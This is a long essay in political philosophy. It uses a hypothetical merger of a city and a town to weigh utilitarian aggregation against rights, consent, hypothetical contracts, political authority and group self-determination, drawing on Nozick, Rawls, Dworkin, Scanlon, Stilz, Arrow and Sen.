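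A theory can treat respect for rights as a goal, so that we should minimise violations, or it can treat rights as side constraints, which limit what each of us may do in pursuing any goal. Suppose a mob will kill five people unless a sheriff punishes an innocent man for the crime that enraged it. Punishing him would violate one person's rights and the killings would violate five people's, so a sheriff whose goal is to minimise violations should punish him. Nozick called the first view a "utilitarianism of rights" because it keeps the structure of utilitarianism and changes only what we count. If rights are side constraints, the sheriff may not punish the innocent man, even if he cannot protect the five any other way.

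If rights violations are so bad, refusing to commit one to prevent five can look irrational. Nozick replied by comparing people with tools. We may use a tool however best serves our purposes, and a thing is still a tool if the rule protecting it lapses whenever breaking that rule is useful enough. A person may not be used this way at all. An instruction to minimise the number of people used as means would itself require using an innocent person as a means.

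The comparison explains what someone who accepts side constraints believes, but it is less help to someone who doubts them, as Nozick admitted. He conjectured that the constraints rest on people's ability to shape their lives by an overall plan and so give them meaning, but the five victims had plans too. He also left open whether a constraint gives way when the alternative is a catastrophe. If it does, somebody has to choose a threshold, whether a hundred deaths or a million, and the number of deaths matters again once it is reached.

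Nozick's best-known objection to adding up utilities is the utility monster, a creature that always gains more from resources than other people lose by giving them up. Suppose 100 people have 10 units of food each, and each unit gives its owner 1 unit of utility. The monster gets 5 from every unit, however much it has eaten. Total utility is 1,000 if the people keep their food and 5,000 if the monster gets all of it, so the sum rule requires giving the monster everything and leaving the 100 people at zero. Sen's pleasure-wizard was only twice as efficient as his neighbour at turning resources into utility. The monster is a harder case for the rule because its gain from each unit never falls, so the rule keeps giving it food until nobody else has any.

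Utilitarians can reasonably answer that no such creature exists, and that our intuitions about one are unreliable because we can't imagine a life thousands of times better than ours. But a large group of ordinary people can affect the total in the same way. If 90,000 city residents each gained 0.2 from the merger, their gains would again add up to 18,000 and outweigh the town's 10,000, although no city resident would notice much difference.

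A welfarist can also respond by giving extra weight to people with less. Adding the square roots of utilities gives about 316 if everyone keeps their food and 71 if the monster eats it all. The best division under this rule gives the monster about 48 units of food and leaves the others about 9.5 each. They lose far less than under the plain sum, but the rule still takes half a unit from each of a hundred people without asking them. Because a welfarist can avoid the worst result without appealing to rights, the monster is a strong objection to plain addition but only a weak argument for rights.

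Accepting side constraints can also have unwelcome consequences. Nozick thought they ruled out taxing people to help others, and he defended a state that does little beyond protecting its citizens from force, theft and fraud. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, Peter Singer took this as a reductio of Rawls's case against utilitarianism, because if the separateness of persons leads to Nozick's conclusions, we should reconsider that premise. Rawls started from the same premise but defended extensive redistribution. *The Separateness of Persons and Liberal Theory* traces the difference to the two men's views of which aspects of personhood matter morally. This seems right, and it means that separateness alone does not determine which rights people have.

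### What consent changes

Suppose a surgeon transplants a woman's kidney into a stranger. She loses 10 units of utility and the stranger gains 18. If she volunteered, she did something admirable. But if the surgeon took the kidney without her consent while she was under anaesthetic for something else, he committed a terrible wrong, even if everyone's utilities are the same in both cases. The rights-based explanation is that she has a right not to have her body cut into, which she waives by consenting.

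Harm without consent isn't always wrong, though. If a bakery opens across the road from an older one, the older baker may also lose 10 units without consenting, and few people think the newcomer has violated a right. So the size of a loss does not determine whether it requires consent. In the merger, the town's residents may have no claim to be consulted if they lose because the city closes a city-owned park they used to visit, but they have a much better claim if they lose because the city starts taxing them. Anyone who objects to the merger on grounds of rights has to say which of the town's losses give residents a claim to be consulted.

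Consent is valid only if the person can refuse, knows roughly what she is agreeing to, and has the standing to waive the right in question. If the city hid a large debt before the town's referendum, residents who voted for the merger would waive very little.

Utilitarians can explain much of this in their own terms. First, people usually know their own interests, so their agreement is evidence that they will gain. Second, everyone would live in fear if surgeons could take organs whenever doing so would increase total utility. The kidney donor is a problem for the first explanation, because she agreed to something that left her worse off. The second is better, but it makes her right depend on how other people would react if they found out. Rawls says utilitarians account for such convictions as "a socially useful illusion". A utilitarian could accept that description, provided the illusion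 is in fact useful.

A strict consent requirement would create a practical problem for governments, because any resident could block a decision by refusing consent. Sen has also shown that even modest individual rights can conflict with the Pareto principle. Several theorists have therefore looked for a substitute for consent.

### Compensation that nobody has to pay

The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test in 1939 that many cost-benefit analyses still use. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off, even if they never pay any compensation. In the merger, the city gains 18,000 units and the town would need 10,000 to be no worse off. If utility transfers one for one, the merger passes by 8,000 units.

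In practice economists run the test in money, so its result can differ from the sum rule's. Suppose each city resident would pay up to $2,000 for the merger, or $18 million in all, and each town resident would need $10,000 to accept it, or $10 million in all. The merger passes. Now suppose the town's residents are rich, and each needs $20,000 to make up for the same 10-unit loss. The town would need $20 million, so the merger fails even though everyone's gain or loss in utility is the same, because the test gives more protection to people for whom an extra dollar adds less utility.

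The compensation test's appeal comes from the Pareto principle. If the city paid, everyone would gain and the town might well agree. Without the payment, the residents stay at 40, and telling them that the city could have compensated them is closer to an insult than a justification. Kaldor regarded the payment as a separate political decision and offered the test as a measure of whether there was more to share. That is a sensible use of the test, but it doesn't connect the test to anyone's consent.

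Nozick argued that even an actual payment is inadequate if the payer alone sets the amount. Full compensation takes 10,000 units and returns the town's residents to exactly 50, but the city would have been willing to pay up to 18,000. A right to refuse is valuable partly because it lets the residents bargain, and the two sides would settle on an amount somewhere in between. If the city may take first and pay afterwards, it keeps the whole surplus, which leaves each of its own residents at about 50.9.

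### Consent in advance

Richard Posner, an American judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, tried in 1980 to connect efficiency with consent more directly. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses has no complaint, because he accepted the risk when he bought it. Posner thought that people likewise accept legal rules that benefit them on average, even if the rules later go against them. For example, the law could make drivers pay for every accident they cause, or only for those they cause through carelessness. Suppose the second rule is cheaper to run and saves each driver $100 a year. If a careful driver injures a pedestrian who also drives, the pedestrian gets nothing, but in Posner's view he received his compensation in advance through cheaper insurance.

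We can apply this to a rule that lets cities absorb towns whenever the total gain exceeds the total loss. Someone with a 90% chance of living in the city, and otherwise in the town, expects to gain 0.8 units per merger, as Harsanyi's impartial observer does. If people move often and each is sometimes on the winning side, the rule may well leave almost everyone better off over a lifetime. But it was never a good bet for a family that has farmed outside the same small town for five generations.

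Even if the rule was a good bet for the pedestrian, he never agreed to it. The lottery player chose to buy a ticket, but the pedestrian only lived under a rule that legislators or judges chose. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin explains why this matters in *The Original Position* (1973), using the idea of antecedent interest, meaning a person's interest given what they know beforehand. Betting on a horse at favourable odds can be in my antecedent interest even if the horse then loses. If I hold a ticket on a long shot, it may be in my antecedent interest to sell it to you before the race for twice what I paid. That doesn't entitle you to take it from me at that price when the horse is about to win.

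### Choosing behind a veil

Harsanyi and Rawls go further than Posner by removing the knowledge that gives people opposed interests. Harsanyi's impartial observer, who could turn out to be anyone, accepts the merger. Chappell and Meissner mention the possible reply that, although the loser is not compensated afterwards, she would have agreed to such trades behind a veil of ignorance.

In Rawls's version, which he calls the original position, people choose principles for their society without knowing their wealth, talents or view of a good life. He argues that they would reject the sum rule and choose equal basic liberties for all, with inequalities allowed only if they benefit everyone, including the worst off. They would also give no weight to some satisfactions that a utilitarian has to count, such as a person's enjoyment of seeing others with less liberty. He has no claim to that enjoyment,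 because it depends on violating a principle he would have agreed to.

Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008), describe the continuing disagreement between Harsanyi and Rawls. Harsanyi thought that giving absolute priority to the worst off could lead to redistribution extreme enough to cause a civil war. The editors point out that economists have often used this rule, called maximin, in models of taxation without extreme results, because taxing the rich too heavily discourages them from earning and leaves less to redistribute. They also note that although Rawls saw the original position as a negotiation among many parties, we can treat it as one impartial observer's choice. This is slightly awkward for Rawls, who criticised utilitarians for applying one person's choice to a whole society.

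Dworkin's main objection applies to both theories. He argues that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker version of a real one. Suppose you would have sold me a painting for $100 on Monday, not knowing it was valuable, and you learned its value on Tuesday. A court should not make you sell it to me on Wednesday just because you would have agreed on Monday. An actual sale on Monday would have bound you, even though your reasons for it would have been just as bad.

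Dworkin allows that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding should consider whether the man would agree to a transfusion. If he would, he loses nothing by not being consulted, because his will at the time already favoured the treatment. But the town's residents are conscious, the city can ask them, and they have already said no, so appealing to what they would have said behind a veil of ignorance replaces their answer with someone else's.

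In another of his cases, two people playing poker discover halfway through a hand that the deck is a card short. One says that the other would surely have agreed beforehand to abandon the hand. The imagined agreement adds nothing to her real point, which is that abandoning the hand is fair and that only someone holding good cards would deny it.

Rawls can accept the comparison. He stresses that the agreement is purely hypothetical, and says we should care about it because its conditions express limits on argument that we already accept, such as the idea that nobody should be able to tailor principles to their own advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* also presents it as a perspective we can adopt when we reason about justice. Dworkin quotes Rawls's explanation and takes it to show that the original position is a product of a deeper theory, not its foundation.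 But Dworkin didn't oppose the method in general. Like Rawls, he relied on hypothetical choices in his account of justice, as Clayton (2015) observes in *Rawls and Dworkin on hypothetical reasoning*.

So the imagined contract can help show which terms are fair, but not that anyone accepted them. In the merger, it might show that the town should get a share of the surplus, perhaps the 10.8 units per resident that leaves everyone at 50.8. The city would still need some other source of authority to impose those terms.

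### What nobody could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism uses a hypothetical test and does not claim that anyone has actually consented. On his view, an act is wrong if any principle that permits it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, argues that Dworkin's objection does not apply to theories like this. Our duty not to injure strangers does not depend on their consent or ours, so the absence of consent is no objection to an account of that duty. Political principles are a harder case, since many people think governments do need consent. Stark argues that the objection can fail there too, given a certain view of how a state's legitimacy relates to its citizens' obligations.

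Scanlon compares individuals' objections one at a time and does not add them up. In his best-known example, Jones has an accident in the transmitter room of a television station, and the only way to spare him an hour of severe pain is to interrupt a football match. Scanlon thinks we should help Jones however many people are watching, because no single viewer has an objection nearly as strong as Jones's.

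Parfit agreed with this answer but not with the reason for it. Perhaps we should help Jones because he is so much worse off than the viewers, and not because their pleasures don't add up. The two explanations give different answers when the small benefits go to people who are badly off. Giving five more years of life to each of a million children with cancer is clearly better than giving fifty years to one adult, even though each child gains less.

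Parfit also attacked the view that small benefits never add up to a large one. Suppose we would always give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of others one extra minute each. If we make this choice once for each member of a community of about 1,051,000 people, everyone gains a year, but choosing the minutes each time would have given everyone two years, since a year has 525,600 minutes. Chappell and Meissner add that the value of each choice does not depend on the others, so the minutes must be better even when the choice arises only once.

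This argument is powerful when people take turns making the sacrifices, because everyone comes out ahead. It seems weaker when the same person always makes them. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) considers the principle that one person may bear a small loss if each member of a large enough share of the population gains more. Suppose the loss is 0.1 units and the gain is 0.2. If the principle is applied a hundred times to the same person, she loses 10 units, as much as a town resident loses in the merger, even though the principle permits every step. The paper suggests restricting such principles to a limited range of well-being. Someone who takes the separateness of persons seriously can make the more basic objection that each choice can't be judged on its own, because whether it is fair to take a little from her now depends on who gave last time.

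A town resident could reasonably reject a principle that permitted the uncompensated merger, since she would lose 10 units and no city resident would lose more than 2 if it were forbidden. If the city imposes the compensated merger, she ends at 50.8 and has no loss to complain about. But Scanlon also allows complaints that aren't about welfare, and the resident can say she has reason to want a choice about who taxes her and runs her children's schools. If a referendum would take a few months and cost the city little, her objection seems stronger than the city's objection to waiting. The hypothetical test would then support a principle that requires actual consent. The result would be less clear if the delay left people without clean water, and Scanlon gives no formula for deciding when a refusal stops being reasonable.

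It is also unclear whose consent the principle should require. If 600 of the town's 1,000 residents vote for the merger, the other 400 haven't waived their rights, and a strict defender of individual rights should say that the merger wrongs them. But most of the residents never consented to the town council's authority either. We can treat the town's vote as decisive, and its council as entitled to govern the residents who lost, only if we suppose that the town has a claim of its own that isn't just the sum of its residents' separate rights.

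## The case from self-determination and jurisdiction

Most people think a town council may govern residents who voted against it, but that the neighbouring city's council would exceed its powers by issuing them the same orders, or even better ones. So any collective decision seems to raise two questions: which option is best, and who may choose. The sum rule answers only the first. Its defenders can add that whoever would choose the best option is entitled to choose, but that further claim needs its own argument.

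### Being right and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund calls it a fallacy to infer that people should have power over others because they know more. His *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006) answers the economist Bryan Caplan, who wanted to give economists and educated voters more influence because they know more about policy. Even if they do know more, Estlund asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being correct were enough, whether Catholics had a right to rule everyone else would depend only on whether Catholicism was true.

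Estlund thinks the question can have good answers. On his account, expertise gives people authority only if a wide range of reasonable citizens could accept that they are experts, including citizens who are mistaken about other things. Claims to political expertise rarely pass this test. For instance, a citizen could reasonably worry that highly educated people share a bias that nobody has yet thought to check for.

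Caplan replied, in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that a test of general acceptability comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. He has a point about majorities, because if the city's economists can't claim authority over the town by being right about the extra 8,000 units of utility, it isn't obvious how the city's voters could claim it by being nine times as numerous. But this weakens the city's position, whether it relies on its experts or voters.

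A. John Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, separates justifying a state from showing that it is legitimate. Justifying a state means arguing, against anarchists, that states of its kind are morally acceptable and that people have good reason to prefer them to having no state. Legitimacy is a relation between a particular state and a particular person. A state is legitimate for her if it alone has a moral right to impose binding duties on her, to have her comply, and to use force if she doesn't. Simmons follows Locke in thinking that a state gets this right from its actual dealings with her, above all from her free consent. A state's general merits don't give it this right, just as a gardening firm's excellent work doesn't entitle it to mow a stranger's lawn uninvited and bill her.

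Simmons also denies that a state can become legitimate just by being popular. If it could, a government could acquire a right to rule by indoctrinating its subjects.

On his view, the city might just be replacing one illegitimate government with another, since most residents never consented to the town council either. To defend the town as a body, we need an account of authority that the town council can satisfy and the city council can't.

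### Authority that depends on results

Joseph Raz treats authority as a service to the people subject to it. Kenneth Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, states the theory's two main principles. Under the dependence thesis, an authority should base its orders on reasons that already apply to the people it is ordering. Under the normal justification thesis, an authority is justified to the extent that people are more likely to do what they have reason to do by following its orders than by following their own judgement. For example, a captain entering an unfamiliar harbour has good reason to obey the pilot, because the captain already wants to avoid the sandbanks and the pilot knows where they are.

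Razian authority can cover some matters and not others. The city might have authority over the town's drinking water, because its engineers can detect contamination that the town would miss, but not over the town's schools. A larger total utility is also not enough to establish this authority. If the city lowers the utility of the town's residents from 50 to 40, it can claim Razian authority only if the residents themselves have sufficient moral reason to accept the loss.

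The obvious objection, which Himma uses as his paper's title, is that being smarter than someone doesn't give you a right to tell them what to do. Suppose a man's neighbour is a doctor who knows exactly what he should eat. He would be healthier if he obeyed her, and he may be foolish to ignore her, but she has no right to order him to stop eating cake. Himma distinguishes using Raz's thesis to decide whom to follow from using it to test whether a state is morally legitimate. Judging by the doctor example, the thesis seems to work better for deciding whom to follow.

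Raz later added a condition that covers her case. He held that on some matters, deciding for ourselves is more important than deciding correctly. A person's diet and a town's political future may be such matters. If so, Raz's theory protects the town, but only because of the added condition. People who disagree about the merger will also disagree about whether it applies.

Richard Arneson, an instrumentalist, argues that nobody has a basic right to power over other people, so whoever holds power must justify it by its results. We let parents control their children because this usually turns out well for the children, and we intervene when it doesn't. He judges democratic government the same way. The results he cares about can include whether people's other rights are respected, so someone can accept his view of authority and still reject the sum rule.

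A woman who chooses her own dinner controls only herself, but when a town council sets the school timetable, some residents control others. This difference is a serious challenge to the idea that the town "governs itself". A defender of self-determination has to explain why being governed by their neighbours is valuable to the people who lose the vote.

### The annexation objection

If good government is all that gives a state the right to rule, a state could acquire its neighbour's territory by taking it over and governing it well. Anna Stilz gives the example of Germany in 1945, which the Allies occupied justly. Suppose the United States had then annexed its zone, made it a state of the union, protected the inhabitants' human rights and given them the vote. Most people think the Germans would still have been entitled to get their country back.

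In *Territorial Jurisdiction*, Taylor calls it an "ideal takeover" when a state gains territory without violence, respects everyone's individual rights and governs justly afterwards. The city's imposed but compensated merger is close to an ideal takeover if the town's residents get a vote in the enlarged city. If the merger still wrongs them, the most likely reason is that the city had no right to impose it.

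The objection is to functionalism, the view that a state's territorial rights depend only on how well it performs its morally required functions. Suppose we could score governments on this, that 70 is a decent score, and that the town scores 85 and the city 90. The maximising version of functionalism gives the right to rule to the best performer, so the city may take over the town, and another city that scored 91 could then take over both. The view that authority belongs to whoever would produce the largest total utility is of this kind.

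On the threshold version, any government that scores above 70 has a right against interference, so the city must leave the town alone. But if the city takes over anyway and a year later its government of the town scores 90, the threshold now protects the city. Stilz objects that on such a view a people's independence holds "only pro tem". Simmons imagines the United States moving its border fence several miles into Mexico and giving everyone inside the new line citizenship and fair courts. It seems absurd that this could give the United States a right to the land within weeks.

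Taylor defends functionalism by revising its account of how a government's rights depend on its performance. A person who attacks someone loses some of his own rights against harm, but only in proportion to the threat. If breaking his finger would stop him, nobody may break his arm. Taylor argues that governments likewise become liable to more interference as they commit worse injustices, so a government might forfeit its right against economic sanctions but keep its right against occupation. On his view, a decent but imperfect government is not liable to a takeover, and neither is one that fails to protect its citizens only because it is poor, since its neighbours could send it money instead.

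Taylor argues that a takeover can be disproportionate even if it makes a country more just, because people have some discretion over how much they do for justice. A talented activist may spend her weekends gardening, even though she would do more good by campaigning, and nobody may force her to stop. Similarly, citizens may reject a takeover that would improve their institutions, as long as their refusal doesn't violate basic rights or prevent institutions from coordinating people's behaviour. Taking over anyway would force them to serve an end that they had no enforceable duty to serve.

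This is a plausible account of what is wrong with the imposed merger. Someone who combines the sum rule with consequentialism can't accept it, because that combination leaves nobody free to choose a smaller total. The account also brings functionalism much closer to its critics' position, because the residents' refusal now matters even when accepting would lead to better government. That is so whether or not Taylor is right that the discretion is part of justice rather than a rival value.

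Taylor also challenges the critics. Under permanent American rule, the Germans' only complaint would have been that the government wasn't theirs, since it would have gained power justly and treated them justly. A separatist region in a well-run democracy may be in the same position, so anyone who thinks the Germans could have left should accept a "primary" right to secede, one that does not depend on mistreatment.

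If Taylor is right, a district that has always belonged to the city may have a claim to leave it, similar to the town's claim to stay out. One could reply that separating the district would cost more, since it shares pipes, debts and bus routes with the rest of the city. That seems a good reason to make the district wait or pay, but not to deny its claim.

### What could give the town a claim

Theories of secession disagree about what gives a group a right to govern itself. They are mostly about states, and most states can lawfully redraw municipal boundaries, so let's assume that no higher law settles the merger. Suppose also that 800 of the town's residents oppose the merger and 200 want it, and that most of the 200 live in a neighbourhood next to the city.

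Harry Beran starts from individual consent. According to Webb's *Is There a Liberal Right to Secede from a Liberal State?* (2006), Beran thinks that people may choose their political associates and that just boundaries reflect people's willingness to live together. The 800 can therefore keep the town out of the city, and the neighbourhood can use the same principle to join it. The theory is less helpful to a merger supporter on the far side of town, since a majority vote she lost would still bind her.

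Webb objects that some duties, such as a parent's duty to a child, don't depend on consent, and that our duties to the state may be similar. Christopher Wellman rejects the consent account in his dissertation, *Liberalism, Self-Determination, and Secession* (1994), because it implies unlimited secession.

Wellman's own theory gives the right to secede to groups that can govern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession* lists his conditions: a majority in the territory votes to leave, the group is willing and able to run a well-functioning state, and the state it leaves can still function. He argues on functionalist grounds that a state may coerce people because it must do so to do its job. If a group could do that job for itself, the existing state does not need to rule it.

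The town already runs its own schools and water supply, and the city manages without it, so the town passes the test if it only has to provide municipal government. It would probably fail if it also had to provide an army and a supreme court. The neighbourhood may leave if the remaining 800 people can still run a town.

Critics worry that Wellman's theory would let rich regions abandon poor ones. If the neighbourhood contains the town's only factory, its secession might halve the town's budget without making the town unviable. Wellman compares secession to divorce, in which the richer spouse may leave but still owes support. According to the encyclopedia entry, no international court can make a new state keep paying, although this is less of a problem for towns within one country.

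Wellman supports self-determination partly by arguing that if we reject it, we may have to accept peaceful annexation. Webb finds this circular, because the natural explanation of why annexation is wrong is that it violates self-determination. The circularity doesn't seem fatal, since philosophers often argue from a clear case to a principle. But the argument won't persuade a defender of the sum rule who sees nothing wrong with peaceful annexation.

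In *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), Stilz tries to explain why self-rule matters. She grants that a vote gives each person very little control. Someone at dinner with a large group of friends is more autonomous if she orders her own meal than if the table votes on what she will eat. But people can value a joint enterprise and accept its way of making decisions, even when they dislike some of the results. Stilz often disagrees with her colleagues about whom to hire, but she would feel disrespected if the dean overruled them, even if he imposed the candidate she had wanted. In her view, a people is self-determining when its institutions reflect a shared political will of this kind and its members have formed that will freely.

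This is a good answer to Arneson's challenge. A resident who loses a vote about the school timetable may still regard the council as hers. She has no such relationship with the city. If a joint referendum of the city and the town approved the merger by 9,200 votes to 800, the result would have little authority over the town, even before we ask who should have had a vote. Stilz says the same about an imagined referendum in which American voters outnumber Germans and approve annexing Germany.

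For Stilz, the 200 have no claim of their own if they accept the town's way of deciding and merely lost this vote. They may have one if they are persistently alienated from the town, hold values consistent with justice, can organise their own representation, and could have separate institutions at reasonable cost. Even then, some local autonomy might be enough to satisfy it. Isolated dissenters have to compromise, because people who live close together need common laws.

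This test would be hard to apply, because an outsider may not be able to tell whether residents share a political will or have just never considered an alternative. Relying on residents' attitudes also brings back Simmons's worry about indoctrination. Stilz allows self-determination to give way to serious risks, such as ethnic conflict or violations of rights, but a gain of 2 units for each city resident does not seem to be a reason of that kind.

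In *National Self-Determination* (1990), Avishai Margalit and Raz ground self-government in the well-being of a group's members. Some groups have a culture that shapes much of their members' lives, and the members' self-respect depends partly on how the group fares. Self-government is valuable when it helps such a group flourish. Margalit and Raz exclude small groups in which everyone knows everyone else, so a town of 1,000 would probably not qualify. It might belong to a larger group that does, for example if it were one of the last places where people spoke a minority language. The group would also have to respect the basic interests of everyone in its territory, which would protect the 200 from mistreatment without entitling them to leave. A utilitarian could accept much of this account, since it makes the right depend on what self-government does for people.

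Allen Buchanan's theory is the most restrictive. He compares secession to revolution and allows it without the state's agreement only as a remedy for serious injustice. The encyclopedia entry lists three kinds: large-scale violations of basic human rights, unjust annexation, and persistent violation of agreements that grant a group autonomy within the state. This view has the advantage of rewarding good behaviour, because a state that treats its people justly need not fear losing territory. Under this theory, the 200 would have no right to take their neighbourhood out of a town that treats them well.

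It is less clear what Buchanan's theory implies for the town. If the city annexes it unjustly, the town may leave again. But the question is whether a peaceful and generous annexation is unjust, and we can't answer that from a list that includes "unjust annexation". The theory needs a separate reason to respect existing boundaries.

### The best result or a simple rule

One possible reason is that people need rules they can follow when they disagree about what would be best. Scott Alexander and some readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, debated this in *Highlights From The Comments On Self-Determination*. Peter Gerdes argues there that it is a mistake to look for features that give a group the right to govern itself. He thinks the whole difference between Ukraine and the American Confederacy is whether the new country makes the world better. Alex Mennen agrees that a group should govern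 itself if and only if that is best for the world.

Mennen argues for judging each case separately because simpler rules go wrong. Never redrawing borders might reduce the number of wars, but he does not think this justified leaving Serbia able to commit genocide against Kosovo's Albanians. He also opposes Russia's annexation of Crimea, even though it was bloodless, because Russia had agreed to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons. Breaking such agreements discourages other countries from disarming.

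Alexander replies that making the world better is "always your ultimate criterion", but that in practice we need simple rules to settle disagreements. In some sense, he wants a man to go to prison only if that makes the world better, but a real society does better with laws that let people know in advance what they can be imprisoned for.

Mennen anticipated this reply, arguing that people who disagree about what is best for the world will also disagree about which rules to adopt. This is a good objection to inventing a new rule, but a weaker one to keeping a rule that people already follow. The city and the town may never agree on how much the merger would help, but both know where the boundary is. Alexander reaches a similar position. He would respect existing borders by default, because changing them is disruptive, and would give decent governments a weak obligation to let people leave.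 *The Prohibition of Annexations and the Foundations of Modern International Law* gives a similar reason for the legal ban: if states could annex territory, state authority everywhere would be easier to disrupt.

A rule can outperform case-by-case judgement even if only total utility matters. Suppose ten cities each expect that annexing a neighbouring town would raise the total by 8,000 units. Six are right, but the other four have underestimated the towns' losses, and each of their annexations would lower the total by 15,000. If all ten go ahead, the gains of 48,000 are outweighed by losses of 60,000, and the total falls by 12,000. A rule requiring each town's agreement would be better even if every town refused, since the total would then stay the same. Some towns would probably agree, because the six beneficial annexations would produce enough to compensate them.

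If the cities' forecasts were more accurate, the rule would do worse than the cities' own decisions. Taylor discusses a similar defence, that international law should ban takeovers because most are violent and predatory. He thinks this may explain what the law should be, but not what is wrong with a takeover that is neither violent nor predatory. If a city could prove that its forecasts were reliable, the argument from simple rules would be much weaker, but Estlund could still ask what gave the city the authority to decide for others.

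### An offer for Greenland

The United States has tried more than once to acquire Greenland, a self-governing territory within the Kingdom of Denmark. In 1946, President Truman offered Denmark $100 million in gold for it, and Denmark refused. By the time Donald Trump revived the idea, Greenlanders had a much stronger legal position. According to Chatham House's *Who owns Greenland?* (2026), the Self-Government Act of 2009 recognises that the island's roughly 57,000 people can choose to change its status by referendum. Independence would then require negotiations with Denmark and the Danish parliament's approval. Greenland could not move directly from Danish to American sovereignty, but it could decide to join the United States after becoming independent.

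In *An Indecent Proposal*, a tongue-in-cheek essay, the political scientist Barry Zellen suggests offering every Greenlander $1 million to join the United States and giving Denmark nothing. For 60,000 people, this would cost $60 billion. If the United States instead paid Denmark the $60 billion, and Denmark handed over the island and passed all the money on to the residents, every Greenlander would still end up with $1 million and an American government. If their utilities are also the same, the sum rule ranks the two deals equally, just as it does the voted and imposed mergers. But Greenlanders could refuse Zellen's offer, whereas the sale would not require their consent.

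This difference matters only if Greenlanders can refuse safely. In January 2026, Chatham House described the threat or even use of force as an apparent American bargaining tool. A vote held under such a threat would be poor evidence of consent. Even without a threat, a referendum would bind the people who lost it. If 60% of Greenlanders accepted the money, the other 40% would also receive $1 million each, but they would live under a government they had voted against. On Stilz's view, whether that wrongs them depends largely on whether they accept how Greenland makes such decisions. On Simmons's view, the majority's acceptance could not give the United States authority over anyone who had refused.

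## Can different people's utilities be added?

With the original numbers, the uncompensated merger raises the total by 8,000. Doubling every town resident's utilities represents their preferences equally well, but it increases the town's loss from 10,000 to 20,000, so the merger then lowers the total by 2,000. A defender of the sum rule has to say which scale to use for the town's utilities when adding them to the city's.

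### A common unit without a common zero

Doubling changes the verdict because it changes the unit, but moving the zero makes no difference. If we add 30 to each town resident's utility under every option, every total rises by 30,000 and the merger still wins by 8,000. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, therefore distinguishes comparisons of differences from comparisons of levels. The sum rule requires us to judge whether a town resident loses more than a city resident gains, but not whether she was worse off to begin with. Under maximin, we have to identify the worst-off person but can ignore the size of everyone else's gains.

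In everyday life we mostly compare how much something would change each person's utility. Harsanyi's example is someone who can't use a ticket to a Mozart concert and wants to give it to the friend who would enjoy it most. That friend may already be the happiest of them.

The British economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that comparisons between different people's utilities are meaningless, because we have direct access only to our own minds and a town resident's choices never show how her loss compares with a stranger's gain. Harsanyi replies that a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless. He admits that if people claim to love an esoteric form of abstract art that leaves us cold, we may be unable to tell whether they enjoy it greatly or are deceiving themselves. He thinks few political decisions depend on cases like this. The merger could be one that does, because a commuter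 who has never thought about local government may find the town's attachment to its council just as baffling.

Even people who reject Robbins's view may doubt that our comparisons are precise enough for adding up utilities. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, observes that the claim that one person is better off than another is easier to understand than the claim that she is three times as well off. The sum rule needs fairly precise information about gains and losses. We may be sure that each town resident loses more than any city resident gains, but we also need to know whether the loss is more than nine times as large, because there are nine city residents for each town resident.

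### What rankings alone permit

Suppose we follow Robbins and use only people's rankings of the options. The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining the rankings satisfies all of these conditions:

- Whatever rankings people have, the method produces a complete and transitive social ranking.
- The method respects the Pareto principle.
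- The social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. This condition is known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail whatever everyone else wants.

Majority rule violates the first condition. Suppose a third of the voters rank independence first, then federation, then merger. Another third rank federation first, then merger, then independence, and the rest rank merger first, then independence, then federation. Two thirds prefer independence to federation, two thirds prefer federation to merger, and two thirds prefer merger to independence, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

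The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a voter's ranking, avoids the circle but violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Roberts suggests we can see it as a utilitarian's best guess. If we know nothing about the gaps between adjacent places in people's rankings, we may as well treat them as equal.

Von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities contain more information than rankings, but Sen showed in 1970 that they don't help as long as we may rescale each person's utilities separately. For any two options, each person has only two numbers, and we can turn 50 and 40 into 50 and 49, or into 50 and −1,000, without misrepresenting anyone's preferences. A third option would give these numbers some meaning, since we might learn, for example, that federation is 70% of the way from merger to independence on someone's scale. But the independence condition doesn't let us use this to rank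 merger against independence.

### Which rescalings should make no difference

Sen's approach starts with utilities instead of rankings and specifies which rescalings of them must leave the social ranking unchanged. These requirements are called invariance conditions. If two sets of numbers represent the same facts, a sensible rule should produce the same social ranking from both. So the more we can compare between people, the fewer rescalings must leave the ranking unchanged.

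*Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) surveys the results for rules that use only utilities and respect a Pareto principle. One of these rules, leximin, is maximin with a tie-breaker. If the worst-off people are equally well off under two options, we compare the next worst off, and so on.

| What we can compare between people | Rescalings that must leave the ranking unchanged | Rules that remain |
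|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any order-preserving change, made separately for each person | Dictatorships |
| Gains and losses | Multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number, and adding a different constant for each person | With anonymity, the sum |
| Levels | The same order-preserving change for everyone | With anonymity, rules that follow one position, such as the worst off |
| Both | Multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number, and adding the same constant | The sum, leximin and some others |

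Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved the second result in 1977. Anonymity means that it doesn't matter which person has which utility. Roberts explains that without anonymity, the rule is a weighted sum.

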